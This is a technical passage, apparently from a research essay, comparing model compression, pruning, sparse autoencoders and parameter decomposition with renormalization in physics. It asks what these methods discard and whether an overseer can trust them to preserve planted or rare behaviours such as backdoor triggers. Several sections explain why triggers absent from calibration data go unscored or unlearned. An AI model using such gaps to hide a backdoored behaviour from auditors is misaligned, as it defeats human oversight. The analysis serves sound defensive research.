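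*Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from the Fisher matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss. The full Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight in the layer, about 17 million for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, so practical methods approximate it. FWSVD (Hsu and colleagues, 2022), the gradient method in the table above, uses only its diagonal. A later method, GFWSVD, fits both G and Σ to one gradient per passage of text. With 256 passages, its estimate of the Fisher matrix has rank 256 at most. Thoma and colleagues instead use every token in the passages, which gives about 524,000 samples.

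With 70% of Llama 3-8B's parameters kept, the token-based method, KFAC-SVD, had a perplexity of 16.23, compared with 34.64 for SVD-LLM, which ignores the gradients, and 41,799 for GFWSVD. So information about later layers helps, but a poor estimate of it can do far more harm than leaving it out.

Other recent methods also weight both sides. *IO-SVD* (2026) builds its output weighting from the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. Thoma and colleagues reimplemented it and measured a perplexity of 11.23 on Llama 3-8B with 80% of the parameters kept, against 10.61 for KFAC-SVD and 14.61 for SVD-LLM. They caution that some of the gaps between two-sided methods could come from implementation details. Ignoring the output side, as SVD-LLM does, does more harm as compression increases. With 60% of the parameters kept, SVD-LLM's perplexity on the same model was 136, and *AA-SVD* (2026) also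 reports that SVD-LLM collapses on two LLaMA-3 models.

Treating inputs and gradients as unrelated can underrate channels involved in rare behaviours, even when the data contain those behaviours. Suppose a channel's input and its gradient are both 10 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest. The true average of the squared effect is 10,000 divided by 1,000, or 10. The formula instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient, which are both 0.1, and gets 0.01. This underrates the channel by a factor of 1,000, and the factor grows as the behaviour becomes rarer.

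All these scores rank directions within a layer, but they are harder to compare between layers. Thoma and colleagues tried dividing a fixed number of parameters among the layers of Llama 3-8B to minimise the total share of score discarded. With 60% of the parameters kept, perplexity was 65.70, compared with 33.97 when every layer kept the same share. They then compressed each layer heavily by itself, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and rescaled that layer's scores to match. Perplexity fell to 27.56. Adding a penalty for errors in early layers, which later layers can amplify, lowered it to 16.08. An overseer who applies one cutoff to the raw scores of every layer is therefore likely to discard too much from some of them.

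### Scoring single weights

Pruning sets individual weights to zero instead of whole directions, but it scores them with similar arithmetic. Zeroing the weight that connects input xⱼ to an output changes that output by the weight times xⱼ. The root-mean-square change is therefore the size of the weight times the root-mean-square of its input. Wanda, a popular pruning method, uses essentially this score. Khilar summarises the argument for it as a claim that the product predicts sensitivity better than either factor alone. AWQ, a method for storing weights with fewer digits, similarly protects the weights that receive large activations.

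Multiplying a weight by the typical size of its input gives a score of 0.3 for a weight of 3 on an input of typical size 0.1, and a score of 2 for a weight of 1 on an input of typical size 2. These are the square roots of the data-weighted scores of A and B when the directions are the coordinate axes. The product doesn't account for correlation between inputs. If two inputs are always equal and opposite and their weights are equal, their contributions to the output cancel, yet each weight can still get a high score.

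### The choice of calibration text

A data-weighted method needs a sample of inputs, known as calibration data, which becomes the reference distribution for every score. Thoma and colleagues ran their main experiments with 256 passages from WikiText-2 and then repeated them with FineWeb, a collection of web pages. These are the perplexities of Llama 3-8B after KFAC-SVD, with 70% of the parameters kept:

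| Test text | Uncompressed | Calibrated on Wikipedia | Calibrated on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 6.14 | 16.23 | 62.84 |
| C4 (web pages) | 9.47 | 107.32 | 40.26 |
| Penn Treebank (news) | 9.90 | 180.42 | 104.42 |

The last two columns use the same original weights, method and compressed size. With Wikipedia calibration, perplexity rises by a factor of 2.6 on Wikipedia and 11 on web pages, so testing the compressed model only on Wikipedia would badly underestimate the damage on web pages. SVD-LLM depends just as heavily on the calibration data. Its WikiText-2 perplexity rises from 34.64 to 181.84 when it is calibrated on web pages instead of Wikipedia. KFAC-SVD's average accuracy on six reasoning and question-answering tests changed much less, from 43.7% to 45.2%, so not everything depends on the match between calibration and test data.

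The amount of text mattered less than its source. For Qwen3-8B with 40% of the parameters removed, using 512 passages instead of 64 lowered perplexity from 20.54 to 17.54. A different random sample from the same collection changed perplexity by at most 1.05.

The abilities that survive pruning can depend on the calibration data. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that pruned models scored 60% higher on a programming test when the calibration data contained code instead of C4 web pages. The study's ranking of methods stayed the same, so a comparison of methods can look robust despite this dependence. The dependence can also go unnoticed until compression is severe. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that C4 was competitive at preserving coding ability under moderate pruning in earlier work, but that this ability collapsed once 60% of the weights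 were removed.

*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that performance on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was fairly robust to the choice of calibration data, while performance on classifying the sentiment of reviews varied a lot. The paper suggests that the robust tasks rely on more general patterns.

More varied calibration text seems to help. In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) chose passages with diverse vocabulary, and this beat random sampling on various pruning benchmarks. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that adding more passages is less reliable. This may be because varied text activates more directions, while more of the same text mostly re-measures directions already covered. An engineer who notices that a model can no longer write code can add code to the calibration data, but an overseer can't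 add examples of a trigger that nobody has identified.

### Directions the data never excite

If no calibration input has any component along a direction v, then Σ^(1/2)v is zero, so v scores zero whatever W contains. Gradient weighting leaves the score at zero, because it multiplies the same zero.

The average error is also the same whether the truncated layer W′ preserves the response to v, erases it or reverses it, so it can't be used to decide how W′ should treat v.

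Such a direction also gives Σ a zero eigenvalue, so Σ^(−1/2) doesn't exist. *Zero Sum SVD* avoids this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the second moments, which makes every direction look slightly excited. Thoma and colleagues needed a multiple of 0.0001 to reproduce its results. With this addition, an unexcited direction with a singular value of 3 scores 0.0009, which is still close to zero.

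Thoma and colleagues make a much larger adjustment for KFAC-SVD, replacing Σ with 0.9Σ + 0.1mI, where I is the identity matrix and m is the average of Σ's diagonal entries. In the two-channel example, m is about 2, so A's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.21 and B's falls from 4 to 3.8. Their scores become 1.9 and 3.8, so B's score is now twice A's, down from 44 times.

This is done for numerical stability, but it also mixes some of the data-free ranking back in. Leaving gradients aside, a direction that the data never excite now counts as if it had a tenth of the average variance. It can outrank a direction with average variance if its singular value is more than about 3.2 times as large. An overseer who worried more about unseen inputs than about model size could raise the 0.1 to 0.5, which would lower that factor to about 1.4. The fit to ordinary text would then be worse, because some of the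 limited number of channels would go to directions that such text never excites.

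## How does renormalization in physics choose what to discard?

A solid of everyday size contains 10²⁶ or more nuclei and electrons (Schollwöck, *The density-matrix renormalization group*), and nobody can solve the equations for all of them. The renormalization group is a family of methods for replacing such a system with a simpler one that behaves the same way at large scales. To choose what to discard, early numerical versions ranked the states of each small piece by the piece's own energies. In the 1990s physicists began to rank them by how much they contribute to the combined state of the piece and its surroundings. This change is much like the one from plain to data-weighted truncation.

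### Coarse-graining and rescaling

*Tensor lattice field theory with applications to the renormalization group* (Meurice, Sakai and Unmuth-Yockey, 2021) traces the idea to Leo Kadanoff's 1966 proposal to describe a system by the average spin in each small block. Each round of renormalization first sums or averages over the finest details (coarse-graining), then changes the units (rescaling) so that the result has the same form as the original and another round can begin.

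The Ising model, a simple picture of a magnet, shows both steps. Each site has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. In a chain, the probability of a configuration is proportional to a product of factors 1 + t·s·s′, one for each neighbouring pair s and s′. The number t lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the magnet gets colder. To coarse-grain, we sum over both values of every second spin. For a spin s₂ between s₁ and s₃, this gives

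```
(1 + t s₁s₂)(1 + t s₂s₃), summed over s₂ = ±1,  =  2(1 + t² s₁s₃)
```

The remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with t² in place of t. Rescaling makes their spacing the new unit of length.

Summing over a spin is different from setting its contribution to zero. If we had deleted s₂, s₁ and s₃ would no longer be connected, and the new t would be 0 instead of t². The truncations in earlier sections are closer to deletion.

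Starting at 0.9, repeated rounds take t to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. The values 0 and 1 never change, and physicists call them fixed points. Near 0, t shrinks with each round, so it is irrelevant there. Near 1, the gap between t and 1 roughly doubles each round, for example from 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap is relevant. A quantity that stays about the same is marginal. These labels depend on the fixed point, and a quantity that is irrelevant near one fixed point can be relevant near another.

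The one-dimensional chain is unusually easy to renormalize. In two dimensions, summing over alternate spins creates direct interactions between distant spins, and Greenspan and colleagues note that truncating these by hand makes the result inexact. Numerical methods therefore need to truncate and need a rule for choosing what to keep.

### Ranking a block's states from outside

Kenneth Wilson's numerical method from the 1970s kept the states with the lowest energy. It solved a small block exactly, kept a few of its lowest-energy states, added more spins, and repeated (Ran, Tirrito and colleagues, 2019, *Lecture Notes of Tensor Network Contractions*). The method worked well for a magnetic impurity in a metal but poorly for chains of strongly interacting quantum spins.

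Steven White and Reinhard Noack found out why in 1992 by studying a single particle in a box. A quantum state gives each position an amplitude, whose square is the probability of finding the particle there. In the lowest-energy state, the amplitude is a single hump that falls to zero at both walls. If we join two such boxes and remove the wall between them, the new lowest-energy state is one wide hump that peaks where the wall was. But every state kept from the smaller boxes is zero at that point, so no combination of them can reproduce the peak. If we keep one state per box, the calculated lowest energy is four times the correct value.

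The low-energy rule fails because it ranks a block's states as if the block ended at a wall. White and Noack got excellent results for the particle by combining states computed with several conditions at the walls. White then found a more general remedy, the density-matrix renormalization group. It places the block inside a larger system, finds the lowest-energy state of the whole system, and keeps the block states with the most weight in that lowest-energy state. Physicists call everything outside the block its environment.

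Let ψᵢⱼ be the amplitude for finding the block in state i and the environment in state j. If the amplitudes are real numbers, the block's reduced density matrix is

```
ρᵢₖ  =  sum over j of  ψᵢⱼ ψₖⱼ
```

The eigenvalues of the block's reduced density matrix add up to 1, and each is the probability of finding the block in the corresponding eigenvector. White's rule keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are also the leading singular vectors of the table ψ, so the Eckart–Young theorem makes this the closest possible truncation of the whole state.

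The formula has the same form as the second-moment matrix Σ, whose entries average xᵢxₖ over a dataset. Each environment state takes the place of one data point, so White's rule is essentially principal component analysis.

*Analytic Formulations of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group* reports White's reasoning that a block strongly coupled to its surroundings is poorly described by the states it would have alone. A state with high energy in the isolated block can still be essential because of the block's coupling to its neighbours. White's method was far more accurate than the earlier approach. In 1993 he and David Huse used it to calculate the ground-state energy per site of a chain of spin-1 particles as −1.401484038971, with an uncertainty of 4 in the last digit.

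Schollwöck also shows that the error in any measurement on the block is at most the discarded probability times the largest value that the measurement can produce. If the discarded eigenvalues add up to one in a million, a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1 changes by at most about a millionth. But the bound holds only for the state used to build the density matrix, and a different state of the same system might depend heavily on the discarded eigenvectors. An overseer who ranks a network's directions on a dataset has the same problem, because the discarded directions might matter on other data.

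Even for that state, Schollwöck warns that real errors are often much larger than the discarded probability. The bound assumes an exact environment, but in practice earlier truncations have already made the environment approximate.

### Reweighting a tensor by its environment

For the two-dimensional Ising model, physicists want to compute the partition function Z, a sum over all configurations that gives more weight to the more likely ones. Its logarithm gives the free energy, from which they can derive other thermal properties. They can write Z as a network of small, identical tensors joined by shared indices, but summing over all the indices directly would take far too long.

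Michael Levin and Cody Nave's tensor renormalization method shrinks the network in stages:

1. Merge two neighbouring tensors into a matrix M.
2. Compute the singular values of M and keep the largest ones, up to a fixed number.
3. Use the kept channels to split M into two new tensors, joined in a different way from the original pair.
4. Merge the new tensors in groups of three, which on a honeycomb lattice leaves a third as many sites.

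The second step is the best possible truncation of M. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *Second Renormalization of Tensor-Network States*, objected that it minimises the wrong error, since the goal is an accurate Z. They collected the rest of the network into an environment matrix Mᵉ and used it to reweight M:

```
Z   =  Tr(M Mᵉ)
Mᵉ  =  U Λ V†                          singular value decomposition
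M̃   =  Λ^(1/2) V† M U Λ^(1/2)          weight M on both sides
Z   =  Tr(M̃)
```

Tr is the trace, Λ holds the singular values of the environment, and † is the conjugate transpose (the ordinary transpose for real matrices). The next step is to truncate M̃ by its singular values and undo the weighting. The same method applied to a layer's weight matrix W truncates G^(1/2)WΣ^(1/2), where Σ measures how strongly inputs excite each direction and G measures how strongly the loss responds. Weighting by inputs alone removes G and leaves the covariance-weighted truncation of WΣ^(1/2).

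Suppose M has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, Mᵉ has 0.1 and 2, and all other entries are zero. Then M̃ has 0.3 and 2 on its diagonal, and Z is 2.3. Keeping only the larger singular value of M reduces Z to 0.3, an 87% loss, while keeping only the larger singular value of M̃ reduces it to 2, a 13% loss.

More generally, the change in Z can't exceed the sum of the singular values that the truncation drops from M̃. The singular values of M alone give no such limit, because the environment could multiply a small one by any amount.

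In physics, the weighting uses a single matrix, Mᵉ, which describes how the rest of the network connects the two sides of M. The engineers' formula leaves out this connection because it treats inputs and gradients as unrelated.

Computing Mᵉ exactly would be about as hard as the original problem, so Xie and colleagues estimated it with the older, unweighted method. Five to ten rounds were enough, and ten rounds covered an environment of 118,096 sites. In *Renormalization of tensor-network states*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2010) also tried an estimate that needs much less computation, building the environment from the singular values of M itself, and it still reduced the error dramatically. But in the last section, a poor estimate of the gradients made a compressed language model far worse than using no estimate did. One likely reason for the difference is that the Ising environment consists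 of more copies of the tensor under study, so a crude guess from that tensor is roughly right.

Xie and colleagues tested the full method on a triangular Ising lattice with 3³⁰ sites (about 200 trillion), keeping 24 singular values at each truncation. Reweighting made the free energy more than 100 times as accurate at the critical temperature, where the magnet changes from disordered to ordered, and more than 100,000 times as accurate far from that temperature. These comparisons are unusually trustworthy because the exact free energy has been known since 1950.

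Undoing the weighting means dividing by the square roots of the environment's singular values. Zhao and colleagues warn that repeating the quick estimate too many times can push the smallest of these values below the computer's precision, and the errors then grow again. Data-weighted truncation has the same problem with directions that a dataset barely excites.

### What reweighting could not fix

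At the critical temperature, the Ising magnet looks statistically the same at every scale, so a correct renormalization method should reach a fixed point, where further rounds leave the tensor unchanged. Evenbly and Vidal (2015), in *Tensor Network Renormalization*, showed that the older method never reaches this fixed point, even when the environment is added. With or without the environment, the number of significant singular values grows with every round, so a truncation of fixed size has to discard more of them each time.

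Coarse-graining should erase correlations confined to a single small square of the lattice, since they have no effect at larger distances. But these correlations connect neighbouring tensors, so they produce large singular values and the truncation keeps them. Some then reappear in the coarser network as if they were large-scale structure.

Before each truncation, Evenbly and Vidal added a step that applies transformations, called disentanglers, to pairs of neighbouring indices. They adjusted the disentanglers to minimize the truncation error. This removes the local correlations, and at the critical temperature the tensor stops changing after a few rounds, apart from small numerical errors. Although the method used no global environment, it was more accurate than an environment-weighted method that kept the same number of values per index. By extrapolation, the original tensor method would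 need to keep about 750 values per index to match the accuracy of the new method with 42.

The original method's accuracy on moderate-sized systems did not reveal the problem. On a lattice of 1,024 spins, the method gave 0.12498 for a standard property of the critical magnet, with or without a simple environment, and the exact value is 0.125. Errors became serious only on much larger lattices.

An overseer may need more than a better score for each direction if the directions themselves mix lasting structure with local detail. Clutter that ranks high may push something more important below the cutoff, even when the test result is excellent.

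### The environment of a network layer

A layer's environment includes both the inputs that reach it and the later layers that use its output. The methods correspond roughly as follows:

| Method in physics | What it ranks by | Closest counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor renormalization | Singular values of a local tensor | Singular values of one weight matrix |
| Density-matrix renormalization | How much the state of the larger system uses each block state | Principal components of the activations |
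| Second renormalization | Singular values after weighting by the environment | Truncation weighted by inputs and gradients |

The correspondence is weakest for inputs. The Ising model's rules determine its environment and give even the rarest configuration its exact weight in Z, but a network's environment includes the people who write its inputs, and the weights don't determine what they will write.

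Control engineers have a method that uses both sides and comes with a guarantee. Balanced truncation, which dates from around 1980, simplifies a system whose internal state x changes over time in response to an input signal u and produces an output y:

```
next x  =  A x + B u
y       =  C x
```

It uses two matrices. P is the covariance of the state when the input is white noise, so it measures how easily inputs excite each direction. Q measures the total squared output that follows if the system starts along a direction and receives no further input. The scores, called Hankel singular values, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. Here are three directions that don't interact:

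| Direction | Variance under white noise | Squared output it causes, per unit of squared signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 |

Principal component analysis would rank direction 3 last because inputs barely excite it, while balanced truncation ranks it first because the system amplifies it so strongly. Balanced truncation's scores also stay the same when the state is rewritten in different coordinates, so they are unaffected by the arbitrary scales that spoil a ranking of separate matrices.

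If the system is stable, the output error is at most twice the sum of the discarded scores, multiplied by the size of the input signal. Dropping direction 1 can therefore cause an error of at most 0.2 times the size of the input. This limit holds for every input signal, including one chosen to maximize the error.

This guarantee is close to what an overseer would want, but it holds only if the system is linear and P comes from white noise. In a neural network, which isn't linear, the downstream gain of a direction can change completely from one input to the next. White noise matters because it excites every direction that any input can excite. If we used the covariance of a dataset as P instead, the guarantee would no longer cover directions that the dataset never excites.

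Bushnaq and colleagues tried a two-sided approach on neural networks in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Their method drops directions that don't affect the output and orders the rest by their effect on the next layer. It finds the directions with the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation in the next layer changes when an activation in the current layer changes slightly. The method isolated the features that mattered in two small models, one trained on modular arithmetic and one on images. In the language models GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M, however, the features still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret than principal components.

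This result is discouraging mainly for readability. The researchers wanted directions that interact sparsely and make sense to people, but a ranking can correctly show what is safe to remove even if its directions do neither.

### Removing the weakest patterns and rescaling

None of these network methods includes rescaling, the second half of renormalization. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add it in a theory of very wide networks. They write the network's output as a sum of patterns, which are the principal components of the outputs over the data. The variance λₖ of pattern k falls off as a power of k, as it does in many real datasets. They treat the patterns with the least variance as fine detail.

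In the simplest version of the theory, training on P examples with noise level κ reproduces a fraction

```
λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)
```

of pattern k in the target. Suppose λₖ is 1/k², κ is 1 and P is 10,000. The network then learns 99% of pattern 10, half of pattern 100 and 1% of pattern 1,000. So the theory has a natural cutoff near pattern 100, and it moves outward as the training data grows.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove patterns, weakest first, until they reach this cutoff. If the patterns were independent, removing the weak ones would leave the rest unchanged. But in networks of finite width, or with a different loss function, the patterns interact, and summing over the weak ones changes the constants in the equations for the strong ones. Rescaling then shows whether an interaction grows or shrinks as patterns are removed. The basic interactions they consider all grow, so the weak patterns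 affect the strong ones even though the network has hardly learned them.

The growth rate is less definite than in ordinary physics. The theory often gives a range of possible rates instead of a single number, because any two patterns can interact, however far apart they are in the ranking.

This is a good argument for correcting a truncated network instead of just zeroing its weakest directions. But it has little bearing on backdoors, because the calculation averages over the data distribution and the randomness of training. It therefore describes typical errors in typical networks, while an overseer has one particular network that someone may have tampered with.

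### Separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues propose to build interpretability tools on renormalization. They distinguish the coarse-graining a network performs in training and in use from the coarse-graining an analyst imposes afterwards, for example with a sparse autoencoder. If its dictionary is larger, a single "scientist" feature may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They argue that a good cutoff should line up with the finest structure the network has learned.

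The main property sought is separation of scales, which means that details below the cutoff can vary within some range without materially changing a chosen large-scale behaviour. The guarantee sought for the discarded directions depends on this property and is conditional on the features that the analysis keeps. Balanced truncation provides a similar guarantee for linear systems.

In physics, this separation usually depends on locality. Most interactions connect near neighbours, so a disturbance at one point affects distant regions only through the regions in between. A network has no obvious notion of distance. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including distance between words in the input and similarity between internal representations, but nobody knows yet which of them, if any, would make the separation possible.

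Discarding small fluctuations is also riskier when an adversary can coordinate them. In a physical system, they tend to cancel because nothing coordinates them. The sum of 10,000 independent contributions of +1 or −1 is typically about 100 in size, but an attacker who can give them all the same sign can make it 10,000. A bound that holds for every disturbance therefore protects against a planted behaviour, but an argument that relies on cancellation doesn't.

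Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that a network's natural scales must be found largely by experiment, that the critical behaviour that makes renormalization so powerful in physics may not occur in networks, and that the tools may need too much compute to run on the largest models. They also say that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no working tool.

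It also lists four possible reasons why removing supposedly unimportant components might damage a behaviour. The analyst may have ordered the components along the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place, or used a notion of relevance that doesn't match the detail the computation depends on. A better ranking or cutoff could fix any of these. The fourth possible reason is a dangerously irrelevant feature, which does shrink under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

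### Dangerously irrelevant quantities

The standard example comes from the theory of magnets. Near the critical temperature, the free energy of a magnet with magnetization m is approximately

```
f  =  r m² + u m⁴
```

where u is positive and r is negative below the critical temperature. The magnet settles where f is lowest, at m² = −r/(2u). In a space with more than four dimensions, u is irrelevant at the critical point. In five dimensions, for example, it halves each time the length scale doubles. It therefore looks safe to set u to zero. But then f falls forever as m grows, and the formula no longer gives any finite magnetization. Making u small has a large effect too: with r at −0.02, reducing u from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises m from 1 to 10.

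Ordinary three-dimensional magnets can have dangerously irrelevant quantities as well. Suppose the spins in a crystal can point in any direction within a plane, but the hexagonal arrangement of the atoms slightly favours six of those directions. At the critical temperature, fluctuations average this bias away at large scales, and the magnet behaves as if all directions were equal. Below that temperature, the spins line up and the small biases on each of them add up, so in a large enough sample their total determines which way the whole magnet points.

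Greenspan and colleagues explain that a quantity of this kind can be irrelevant near one fixed point but relevant near another. In the crystal, the preference shrinks near the critical point but grows near the fixed point that describes the ordered magnet. A physicist who ranked it only at the critical temperature would correctly find it irrelevant there, but would be wrong to delete it.

The damage also depends on what one measures. Deleting the preference would hardly change the strength of the magnetization just below the critical temperature, so a test of strength alone would not detect the deletion. Only a test of direction would show that the magnet no longer favours any of the six directions.

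## What do learned decompositions leave out?

The rankings so far order directions that come straight from linear algebra, such as singular vectors and principal components. Interpretability researchers more often train a second model to find the directions, hoping that each will match one recognisable idea or one piece of computation. This training leaves out any direction that doesn't lower the loss enough, and it produces no ranked list with a visible cutoff.

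### The saving from one dictionary entry

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, describes each activation vector x with a dictionary of directions called features, usually many more than x has coordinates. An encoder computes which features are active on a token and how strongly. A decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss in a general form, which for one common design becomes

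```
loss  =  average of ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ × average number of active features
```

The number λ is the penalty for each active feature. Another common design, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest features on each token.

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activations on a fraction p of tokens. If the dictionary lacks it, the squared error rises by at most about a² on those tokens and not at all on the rest. An entry for the feature can therefore lower the average error by at most about pa²:

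| Feature | Size a | Frequency p | Largest saving, pa² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but common | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Strong but rare | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Responds to a trigger absent from the data | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Each time the strong feature appears, missing it causes a hundred times as much squared error as missing the weak one. But the strong feature is so much rarer that an entry for it reduces the average error by only a hundredth as much as an entry for the weak one.

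The sparsity penalty applies only when a feature is active, so it doesn't keep the rare feature out as long as a² exceeds λ. Learning the feature then gives a net reduction in loss of p(a² − λ), which is small but positive. But a dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training tends to use them for the features that reduce the loss most. Examples are also scarce, since 100 million tokens would contain the rare feature only about 100 times. Engels and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the frequency of particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods predicted whether a dictionary had learned features for them.

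The reduction in reconstruction error from representing a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the feature's frequency times its squared size. This is much like a covariance-weighted score, so an SAE also has a reference distribution, which is the text it was trained on.

### How much SAEs leave unexplained

Researchers sometimes use "dark matter" to mean the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the term covers several different quantities, so their values should not be treated as interchangeable estimates of one unexplained fraction.

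Engels and colleagues studied the error vector x − x̂ in published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. A linear function predicted the error's size even better. Small and large SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

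Larger dictionaries shrank the linearly predictable part of the error. In the middle layers, the rest stayed roughly constant for a similar number of active features. Engels and colleagues suggest that the shrinking part contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the constant part may not be a sparse sum of features. If so, a bigger dictionary will not remove it. Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

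Training a dictionary on narrower data can help it capture features it would otherwise miss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error with less linear structure. The pa² formula predicts something like this, because a medical term that occurs once in 100,000 general tokens but once in 1,000 clinical tokens has a hundred times the saving on clinical text. To use this method, an overseer has to guess first which domain matters.

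The usual measure of success, the share of variance explained, can also hide a large error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models. A few coordinates in these models take enormous values on certain tokens, so in the middle layers the first principal component alone holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly, which gives

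```
unexplained share overall  ≈  (1 − w₁) × unexplained share of everything else
```

where w₁ is the first component's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything else amounts to only about 0.1% of the variance. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total while missing 33% of everything else. Across the models for which Delisle and Tan report this figure, their standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33%.

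Delisle and Tan also ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of the models, the top-ranked features were less reproducible than features picked at random. An average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in another SAE trained on the same data from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

The cause was again the first principal component. Several features jointly reconstructed it, and their parts in other directions cancelled out. Removing one of these features broke the cancellation and damaged the output, so the feature scored as important. But each training run divided the reconstruction among features differently. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. The error outside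 that component also fell, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

An overseer who reads the 50 highest-scoring features may be reading a chance result of one training run. Correcting for this takes little effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Splitting the weights into components

An SAE's error is a separate vector for every input. Nobody can examine the error on a trigger without first having the trigger. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead, so whatever it fails to explain is a fixed matrix that exists before any input arrives. It writes each weight matrix as

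```
W  =  U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ
```

Like a channel of the singular value decomposition, each component UᵢVᵢᵀ reads the signal along Vᵢ and writes the result along Uᵢ. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns. The remainder Δ is the matrix minus the sum of its components, so the components and Δ always add up to the matrix exactly.

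A second network reads the model's activations and gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. An importance of 0 means that anyone should be able to ablate the component there (remove it or scale it down) without changing the model's output. Training tests this by multiplying each component by a mask:

```
mask            m  =  g + (1 − g) r,   with r anywhere from 0 to 1
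faithfulness    average squared entry of Δ
minimality      sum of g^q over all components, averaged over tokens
reconstruction  KL divergence between the original and masked outputs
```

The KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Δ has importance 0 by definition. The exponent q falls during training, from 2 to 0.4 in the main language-model experiment, which makes the minimality loss increasingly like a count of the components in use.

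*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) chooses r at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor method, VPD, which also searches for the values of r that do the most damage.

The search matters because components can cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both doesn't change the output, so both would pass as unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components together. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD would have to count both as important.

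Random masks would catch that example, but with thousands of components they may almost never produce the worst combination. An unrestricted search for that combination is too strict a test, because it could keep all the accidental interference that raises the output and remove all the interference that lowers it. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

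The adversarial search is over which components to ablate. The inputs remain ordinary samples of text, so the result is a worst case over edits to the network, not over inputs.

### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in the four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 ended up with an average importance above one in a million. A typical token needed 205 of them. The table shows the model's loss after removing Δ, and how much of the original training compute it took to reach the same loss:

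| What remains | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, including Δ | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Removing Δ raises the loss by only 0.01, but the model needed roughly the last 18% of its training compute to lower it by that much. The bottom row shows a more serious drop in ability.

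The decomposition was only partly robust to adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components are therefore essential.

Testing components under only one kind of ablation can be misleading, as an example in the paper's web edition shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the fewest components that would preserve this prediction, without testing other ablations. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. These six suggest a simple explanation, in which one path carries the princess's gender and another uses the verb to predict a pronoun. But when an adversarial search chose how strongly to include the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such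 ablations kept 150 components, and the probability still fell to 0.443 in the worst case. The six-component explanation shows how the model could produce "her", but it leaves out most of what the model does on that sentence.

### The attempt on larger models

In its May 2026 post announcing VPD and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. The next large test had discouraging results for VPD itself. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. Accuracy for VPD's components was 37% in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B.

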